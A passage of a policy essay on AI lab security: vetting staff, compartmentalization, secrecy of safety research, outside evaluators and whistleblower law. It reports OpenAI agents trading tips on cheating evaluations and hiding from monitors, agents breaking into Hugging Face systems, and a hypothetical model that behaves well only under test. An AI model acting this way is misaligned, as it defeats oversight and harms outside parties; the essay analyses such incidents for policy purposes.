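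These effects are moderate on average, but a lab cares most about a few exceptional people, for whom other countries will compete hard. The comparison with vetting is also loose. A professor under the China Initiative faced prison for mistakes on a form, while an engineer who fails a lab's check might only move to another team. Labs also pay far more than universities, which should make people more willing to accept intrusive questions. Foreign staff are nevertheless watching for signs that vetting resembles the China Initiative. After the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's offices, OpenAI employees discussed on the company's internal messaging system whether the administration would press the company to stop hiring foreign nationals.

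### The case for stricter checks

People who want stricter checks can accept all of the arithmetic above and still argue that, if a stolen training method is worth a billion dollars to a rival, it is reasonable for a lab to interview 100 honest employees to find four recruits. The interviews are unpleasant, but the lab can compensate people for lost time and move them to other work on full pay in the meantime. On this view, a lab can flag a fairly large number of employees as long as it doesn't treat a flag as proof of guilt.

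A foreign government can coerce a loyal employee by threatening the employee's family. Relatives in an authoritarian country are therefore a vulnerability, and a lab that doesn't ask about them for fear of seeming prejudiced leaves its employee to deal with the threat alone. This seems to be the best argument for asking about foreign ties. It also implies that the lab should treat an employee who reports a threat as a victim, because if people lose access after reporting pressure on a parent, other employees are likely to keep quiet about threats to their own families.

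Some go further and want the industry to focus on hiring citizens. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire revived the argument after the OpenAI arrest. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". Emil Michael of the Pentagon had already written in court papers in March that his department's concerns about Anthropic included its reliance on staff with ties to China.

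A citizens-only rule would simplify export compliance and make more of the staff eligible for clearances. But it would exclude a large part of the talent that labs compete for, and it wouldn't keep out spies who are citizens, such as Ames and Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee convicted of acting as a Saudi agent. Mulligan proposed almost the opposite, a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers. That would free them from the deemed-export rules and let the government consider them for clearances, although it wouldn't make their relatives abroad any safer.

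Stricter vetting also requires people who can do it well. Ma notes that Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand from AI companies exceeds the supply of experienced staff. An inexperienced reviewer with a list of an employee's foreign contacts is likely to rely on the most visible fact about the employee, usually where they come from.

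## Secrecy and the openness of safety research

Even good vetting will miss some spies, so security advisers also try to limit how much each employee can learn. A lab that follows this advice shares less information between teams, and usually less with outsiders. This is a problem for safety research, which is useful largely because outsiders can check it and other labs can copy it.

An agency doesn't have to order any of this. If the FBI warns a lab that a foreign service is approaching AI researchers at conferences, the lab's security staff will probably ask who is going to the next one, what they plan to present and whom they expect to meet, and soon someone will be reviewing the slides. As with vetting, the incentives favor caution, because nobody notices when a useful talk isn't given.

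### RAND's levels for protecting insights

The RAND study of algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives the fullest account of what such advice leads to. It defines five security levels for insights, matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's five levels for model weights. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

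A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, in a document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. The study therefore makes compartmentalization the central principle. Compartmentalization reduces the number of people and devices from which a thief could get a given idea, and it keeps any one person from knowing enough to reproduce the whole system.

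The study illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | Other limits on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | Ordinary account security |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Sharing by need to know, enforced mostly by custom |
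| 3 | Someone on the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | Codewords, a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, monitoring for unusual behavior |
| 4 | Two people on the other team must approve, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her | Review of publications and social media, approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure |
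| 5 | She doesn't know who is on the other team, so an administrator passes on her request and a security officer reviews the answer | Government-style clearances, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, possibly housing on site |

The first two levels place little burden on a lab. Staff start to notice the constraints at level 3, and RAND expects stricter measures to slow development and reduce collaboration. At level 5, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is particularly hard on AI researchers because they often combine ideas from several areas. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and that strict measures were expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab would gain enough security to justify the expense.

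Secrecy may hinder safety researchers more than most other staff. Suppose a model has started cheating on its tests, and a safety researcher wants to know why. The cause is probably in its training, perhaps in how the lab graded its answers. At level 3 or above, she may get only a summary written by the training team, so the people whose work she is checking decide what she sees. The lab could give her access to every compartment, but that would make her an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. A reasonable compromise is to place a few safety researchers permanently inside the training compartment, although their colleagues outside it would have trouble checking their conclusions.

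### Which safety research would help a thief

The RAND study takes no position on which insights a lab should keep secret. For safety research, the answer depends mostly on how much outsiders would gain from publication and how much a rival would gain. Nobody has measured either, so these ratings are rough:

| Kind of work | Benefit to outsiders | Value to a rival | What a lab could usually publish |
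|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | High | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Scores, methods and failures, without test questions that would help someone build a weapon |
| Incident reports | High | Low, unless they reveal a training method | What happened, how the lab noticed and what it changed |
| Interpretability methods, which examine how a model works internally | High for other researchers | Usually low | Nearly everything |
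| Training methods that also raise capability | High if they make models safer | High | It depends on the method |
| Descriptions of safeguards | Moderate | Low for a rival, but high for someone trying to get around them | The general design and test results, without known gaps |

Incident reports are the easiest case for openness. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. An earlier account could have warned other labs and website owners without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

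OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and was using internally. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's evaluations hadn't caught, so the company paused access and built new evaluations based on the failures. A rival could learn from this account that OpenAI had such a model, but would learn much less about how to build one.

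Decisions about secrecy are harder for training methods, which can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to give AI systems goals that are difficult to write down. It later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of an insight that would have been worth stealing before it was published.

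But keeping RLHF secret would also have made it harder for outside researchers to study its faults, such as a tendency to make models tell users what they want to hear. And a rival that copies a safety method may get a safer model as well as a more capable one. The copying is a loss if the rival model's power is more worrying than its unreliability, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether it is.

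Interpretability research can also help advance capabilities. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on this work to help design a new model architecture, which they presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. The example is mild because the architecture didn't replace the transformer, but it shows why a cautious reviewer might hesitate over a paper that seems to be purely about understanding models.

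A lab can often publish the design of a safeguard and withhold the working parts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen what users ask and what a model answers, and reports on more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat them. Outsiders can judge the approach from this information. If Anthropic also released the trained filters, an attacker could practice on a private copy until something got through.

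### The NSA and the cryptographers

The closest precedent in science is a dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers. Governments dominated cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that publishing cryptography research could violate arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, who thought the students would be more vulnerable in a legal fight. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted both after public protests. The same year, the Justice Department concluded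 that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to restrain private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried persuasion instead. In 1981 a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication but could refuse any changes it requested. George Davida, who had received one of the secrecy orders, was a member of the group and dissented.

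Voluntary review couldn't prevent publication by people who didn't want to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, and agreed not to publish it when the agency objected. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

By then the argument had spread to other fields. In August 1982, pressure from the Pentagon led authors to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of Western technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific publication.

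The Corson report recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the work that clearly needed secrecy. In between, it allowed limited controls where four conditions held together:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military uses, or it involves production techniques with both civilian and military uses.
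- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries that protect it equally well.

If China replaces the Soviet Union in the third condition, some AI training methods could meet the first three. Many of those would fail the fourth, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek discover and publish methods of their own. Most incident reports and evaluation results would fail the second or third, since knowing that someone else's model cheats on tests has little military value.

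President Ronald Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. The products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government was to use classification where national security required control. This discouraged officials from restricting unclassified papers through informal pressure. Later administrations reaffirmed the policy.

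But NSDD-189 offers the labs little protection. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. The Commerce Department's export rules similarly exempt research that its authors intend to publish, but only if they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A lab that gave an intelligence agency a say over its safety papers might therefore lose the exemption for that work until it was published.

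Academic cryptographers largely won the freedom to publish. They built a field with its own conferences and journals, and public-key methods now protect online payments. Publication also exposed weak designs. Merkle and Hellman published an encryption scheme in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke its basic version four years later. Foreign governments and criminals also gained access to better encryption, which was a loss for the NSA. The US government kept restricting exports of encryption products long after it had mostly stopped opposing the publication of papers, and it did not substantially relax those rules until 2000.

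Secrecy also worked sometimes. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Outside researchers didn't publish it until about 1990. Britain's GCHQ also discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret, but academics published them only a few years later. Secrecy therefore gained the NSA more than 15 years and GCHQ very little, a difference that would have been hard to predict.

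Labs are also more prone to secrecy than universities. Hellman could ignore the NSA because Stanford supported him and he wanted to publish. An AI researcher's employer owns the results and may have its own reasons for keeping them secret, as Xerox presumably did.

### Why labs already publish less

The leading labs were becoming more secretive before the White House offered them help against spies. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI work.

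Some of this secrecy has reached safety research, in at least one case for reasons unrelated to foreign spies. According to the same article, DeepMind blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile, although a person close to DeepMind said the company didn't generally block papers about security flaws.

The broadest measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, also suggests growing secrecy. It scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers also changed the questions and the set of companies, which may account for some of the fall.

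Anthropic gives a safety reason for withholding some of its research. It said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. That reason would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors and nobody was trying to steal from it.

Some evidence also points toward openness. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on its use of AI in its own research, arguing that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside labs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This suggests that secrecy was not the company's only concern.

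No public evidence shows that a lab has withheld safety research because an intelligence agency advised it to. The closest case is the reported pause in AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, but that research was about what models can do to encryption, not about making models safer. Closed offices and need-to-know rules don't prove state influence either. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the labs founded, recommends giving each person the minimum access necessary and labeling sensitive information. It describes these mostly as existing cybersecurity practices.

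State advice could still be affecting what labs publish. The advice would normally be private, and a lab that followed it could truthfully say that it was also protecting trade secrets. A withheld paper might have helped both a competitor in California and a foreign intelligence service, so outsiders can't tell from its absence which one the lab had in mind.

### What outside evaluators may publish

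Outside evaluators are a partial substitute for publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and set out their terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

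| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Tests of one model under a confidentiality agreement | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
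| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The first row describes an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026). The newer terms are considerably better, but the labs were reluctant to give up control. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes the lack of a veto. This is progress, but even without a veto, a company can remove a lot from a report.

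The first big test came on November 5 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR used interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models to examine how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

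METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

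Evidence that AI is rapidly speeding up AI development is the hardest kind of safety research to sort into what to publish and what to keep secret, because it is among the most important things a lab could tell the public but also shows competitors which parts of their own research to automate first. Anthropic's explanation is consistent with ordinary commercial secrecy, fear of a foreign rival or a wish to slow the race, and METR's report doesn't show which mattered most.

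METR did get one valuable protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

The redactions didn't prevent criticism either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

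Evaluators' dependence on the labs can also limit what they investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited them to about a week of events and a few days in its offices. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that such groups want to stay on good terms with a company so that they can keep working. METR's later agreements give it more access, but neither lab is legally required to renew them.

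### If some of the evidence were classified

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify a lab's research, however sensitive, only if the government owns or controls the information or if it was produced by or for the government. The parts of a lab's work most likely to become classified are therefore threat briefings, the results of an NSA red-team exercise and research under a classified contract. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or restrain competition.

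Classified findings could matter a great deal to an evaluator. Suppose METR is assessing whether a lab could keep a foreign service from stealing its weights, and an NSA red team has recently shown that it couldn't. If the result is classified, the lab can't tell uncleared evaluators about it. METR might then publish a reassuring report without knowing that anything was missing. Its right to disclose redactions wouldn't help, because nobody would have redacted anything.

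A clearance would let an evaluator read the red team's findings, if the agency agreed that the evaluator needed them. But foreign citizens on the evaluator's staff would normally be excluded, and the evaluator would depend on the government as well as the lab for access. An agency that disliked one of the evaluator's reports could withhold the next set of findings.

Access to the most sensitive intelligence would also make it harder for safety researchers to publish. People with that access usually sign agreements to submit related writing for government review, even after they leave the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. He lost his earnings from the book, although the government didn't claim that it contained classified information. An evaluator who had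 signed a similar agreement might need the NSA's approval to publish criticism of how the NSA was protecting a lab.

Clearances would also limit what evaluators could discuss with their own colleagues. METR already restricts its most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Other staff may not even know which developer those researchers are working with. If the evidence were classified, METR could no longer decide for itself to bring in another expert when the team was unsure about a result.

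Cleared reviewers can nevertheless be useful to the public. Members of the Corson panel received classified briefings before publishing their conclusion that universities weren't a major source of Soviet technology. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear weapons sites, is a more permanent example. Its cleared staff can examine secret work. The board publishes its recommendations unless they contain classified information, and the energy secretary has to respond to them.

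The board can criticize the Energy Department because the board's access is guaranteed by a law that the department can't cancel. No such law gives METR access. Evaluators of AI labs who hold security clearances would need a law that kept both the lab and the intelligence agencies from cutting off their access, and that let them report when secret evidence had changed their conclusions.

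## Whistleblowing inside a protected lab

Outside evaluators see only what a lab agrees to show them, so a danger inside a lab may become known only if an employee reports it. Monitoring meant to catch spies can also expose that employee, and government secrecy rules limit whom the employee may tell.

### Why a whistleblower can look like a spy

An insider-risk program mostly looks for unusual behavior. Its software may flag an employee who opens another team's files, copies many of them at once or writes to an unfamiliar address outside the company. A safety researcher who suspects that managers are hiding a failed test might read another team's reports, save copies in case someone deletes them, and contact a lawyer or a congressional office. The software would probably flag her too. She also has reason to act quietly, since asking openly for the reports could alert the managers she suspects.

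A leak investigation can easily capture whistleblowers' communications, as one did at the US Food and Drug Administration in 2010. After a manufacturer complained that someone had leaked confidential information about its device, the agency put monitoring software on the computers of five scientists who had been warning that it was approving unsafe medical devices. The software collected about 80,000 pages of material, including messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it only wanted to find the source of the leak. That was a legitimate aim, but the agency ended up reading the scientists' complaints about it.

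Managers can also use a security team to hunt for a whistleblower. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticizing a senior hire. The bank's security staff got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author. British regulators fined Staley about £640,000 in 2018. The labs' new security chiefs often come from the FBI or the intelligence agencies, so they could ask for similar help quite easily.

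No public case shows an AI lab's search for spies exposing a whistleblower. But compartmentalization will make whistleblowers easier to find, because fewer people see each document. In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, mailed a classified report to a news site. Investigators found that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed the site from her work computer. Under RAND's stricter security levels, some documents would carry a different hidden mark for each reader, so a lab might be able to identify the leaker from a single page.

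### Telling them apart

Security staff can try to tell a whistleblower from a spy by looking at what the person copied. A spy would probably want training code or weights, while a whistleblower would want test results and emails that show what managers knew. This works less well when the complaint is about poor security, because evidence of a lab's weaknesses that would help a regulator would also help a thief.

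The number of documents taken is a weaker clue, partly because a frightened employee may copy a whole folder when there is no time to choose. The count can also be disputed. The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that Edward Snowden had removed more than 1.5 million NSA documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden's defenders reply that this is the number of files he could have taken, not the number he took.

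Knowing where the material went helps more. A transfer to a foreign company looks different from an email to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct at a government agency. But a security team that finds an email to an inspector general has identified a whistleblower, even if it then closes the case. A program could avoid this by not recording contacts with a published list of official hotlines and lawyers. Spies could abuse that exception if it covered any lawyer they named, so the lab would have to keep the list short.

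The lab can also change who sees an alert. Analysts could work with code numbers instead of names until they had evidence of theft, and someone outside management, such as a lawyer who reports to a committee of the board, could decide whether to reveal the name. That person could also check, without telling the employee's boss, whether the employee had already raised a concern. An open complaint should change who runs the inquiry but shouldn't end it, because a competent spy could file one as cover before copying anything.

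These measures would reduce accidental exposure but wouldn't do much against a chief executive determined to find a critic. It is easy to work out whom a code number stands for when only six people have read a document. If the FBI is already investigating, it may need the name immediately.

### The law in December 2026

Contracts used to be the most visible obstacle to speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which later backed down. A less visible problem is that most American whistleblower laws for private companies cover reports of lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even when no one has broken a law.

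California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It prohibits developers of the largest models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. According to FindLaw, employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

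SB 53's whistleblower protections rest on narrow definitions. Sayidali and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. So the law would give little help to an engineer who feared that the military would lawfully use a model in a catastrophic way.

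Late amendments to California's SB 53 reduced the number of people it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees are still protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, but only if California law governs their employment contracts. That condition leaves out most of Google DeepMind's staff in London. LawAI also finds it unclear which jobs make someone a covered employee.

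Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the whistleblower every month, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

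No comparable federal law exists yet. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May with support from both parties, would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. It would also cover reports of any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal state-of-the-art AI. Whistleblowers could go to Congress, regulators, law enforcement or the appropriate people inside the company. A whistleblower who won a case would get the job back and double back pay, and an employer couldn't use a contract to force the dispute into arbitration.

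BillTrack50 recorded no action on the bill after it was referred to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had approved its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). There is no sign that the protections had become law by early December.

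The European Union gives whistleblowers stronger protection over how they obtain information. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Someone who makes a proper report isn't liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. An employee who copied files against company policy could therefore still be protected. The directive also protects people who go to the press if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. However, it doesn't override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. An employee in San Francisco could write to the EU's AI Office but would struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer. If the report contained controlled technology, sending it to Brussels might be an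 illegal export.

In the United States, the main protection for people who hand over documents is section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. It gives them immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers filing the secret under seal in a lawsuit. But someone reporting a danger that breaks no law may not qualify, and the immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum continue its suit against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because the court didn't yet have evidence of what he planned to do with them.

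### One employee in three situations

Suppose an American researcher at a San Francisco lab tests models before release. She finds that an unreleased model behaves well only when it detects a test, and she fears it could escape the lab's control. Her managers want to use it inside the company anyway. What she can do about it depends on where her evidence comes from:

| Evidence | Whom she may tell | What protects her | What a mistake could cost |
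|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company secrets | The right managers, the internal channel, California's attorney general or a federal authority | SB 53, and trade-secret immunity if she reports a violation | Her job and a lawsuit |
| A government warning held by the lab | The same people if the warning is unclassified, otherwise only cleared officials who need to know | SB 53 for a lawful report, but usually no contractor law | Her job, and up to ten years in prison if the warning is classified |
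| Classified work for an intelligence agency | The agency's head or inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, the intelligence community's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees | Federal rules that the executive branch enforces | Her clearance, her job and up to ten years in prison |

If the information is an ordinary company secret, the employee's best move is to compare the managers' plan with the lab's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the plan breaks the framework, she is reporting a violation and can use the trade-secret immunity. If she has found a danger but no violation, SB 53 may still protect her job, but her right to hand over documents is less certain. If she tells a journalist, the lab can probably fire her and sue. She is unlikely to go to prison, since federal prosecutors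 would have to prove that she intended an economic benefit for someone other than the secret's owner.

A whistleblower's legal risk also depends on how she gets her evidence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal computer-crime law by misusing files they are entitled to open, though they may break it by opening files that are off limits to them. So as a lab divides its research into compartments, a search for evidence that would once have only breached company policy could become a crime.

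Next, suppose the FBI warns the lab's head of security that a foreign service has found a way into the computers that hold the model, and the head of security mentions this to her. She would want to include the warning in her report because it makes the danger more urgent. If the warning is unclassified, she probably can, but the lab could fire her and say it did so because she broke its agreement with the FBI, not because she reported a danger.

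If the warning is classified, she can't repeat it to California's attorney general or to her uncleared manager. The federal law on communications intelligence, which covers NSA intercepts, applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully reveals such information, whether or not they have a clearance. She may not know the warning is classified, since someone without a clearance should never have heard it. The safest course is to send California only what she found in her own tests and take the warning to the FBI or the inspector general of the agency that issued it.

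The laws that protect federal contractors' employees wouldn't normally protect a lab employee who reports wrongdoing, because receiving warnings about spies doesn't make the lab a federal contractor or grantee. The FBI is also an awkward place to report, since it is helping the lab and may not want to embarrass a partner. If agents asked the lab for its side of the story, the lab might guess who had complained. Even if she reported to California instead, the text published by Counsel Stack lets state officials pass employees' reports to the federal government, though they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security.

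Finally, suppose she has a security clearance and is adapting the model for the NSA. Two laws protect employees of most federal contractors when they report danger or misconduct. Section 4701 of title 10 covers companies working for the Pentagon and NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 covers the rest. Both protect reports to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager at the employee's own company, and both let the employee sue if the government doesn't grant relief within about seven months. But neither covers reports about an intelligence agency's activities or about something learned while working for one. The NSA is an intelligence agency as well as part of the Pentagon, so neither law would protect her, though section 4701 would still protect a colleague adapting the same model for the Army.

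The contractor whistleblower laws might not protect even people doing Army work. The Pentagon made its 2025 deal with OpenAI through an "other transaction agreement", which follows different rules from an ordinary contract or grant, and it isn't clear that the laws cover people working under these agreements.

For NSA work, she would have to rely on laws written for the intelligence agencies. President Obama's directive PPD-19 banned retaliation against intelligence employees in 2012 but did little to protect contractors' employees from dismissal. Congress extended the protection to them in January 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 3234). She can report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to the officials and committees in the table, but the law doesn't clearly protect her if she tells only her managers at the lab. The law also doesn't expressly allow her to sue.

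Section 3341 of the same title forbids an agency from revoking her clearance in retaliation, and she can receive up to $300,000 in damages if her appeal succeeds. The appeal stays within the executive branch, consistent with the courts' reluctance since *Egan* to second-guess clearance decisions. A panel led by the intelligence community's inspector general can review an agency's decision but can only recommend a remedy.

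An employee who tells California's attorney general, METR or an uncleared director of her company what she learned from classified work could go to prison. Reality Winner was sentenced to more than five years for leaking a single classified report. An employee who works on both the commercial and classified versions of a model must therefore remember which version each fact came from, because it may be a crime to report a classified fact to someone who would be the right recipient for a commercial one.

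### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its own AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's separate inquiry.

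OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but didn't say what they were. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

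The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni blames the company for putting its near-term interests ahead of safety.

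In a letter they published on October 8, the three denied telling *The Information* about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that the dismissals would frighten their former colleagues and give OpenAI an excuse to limit METR's access. OpenAI announced broader access for METR and three other assessors in November, so the second fear seems not to have come true.

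Neither ABC News nor Forlini reports any allegation that a government agency requested the dismissals or supplied evidence for them. News of the dismissals broke the day after OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room, but no public evidence connects the two. The break-in itself drew political interest, but this was congressional oversight of OpenAI and unrelated to protecting it from spies. In a letter of September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited the outside audit.

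The public record doesn't show who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who reads an executive's mail without permission, and it may have good reasons not to publish its evidence. But OpenAI would give the same explanation whether it had caught people mishandling secrets or punished them for being too frank with an auditor. OpenAI hasn't said whether its monitoring systems played any part. Such systems would probably record that an executive's mailbox had been opened, but not whether Wang had permission to open it.

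The law would probably have given Korbak little help with his conversations with METR, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists outside evaluators as recipients of disclosures. His right to speak to METR depended on OpenAI's permission, so OpenAI could dispute afterwards how far that permission went. A lab that invites evaluators could avoid such disputes by putting in writing what its staff may tell them and promising not to punish honest mistakes.

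### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

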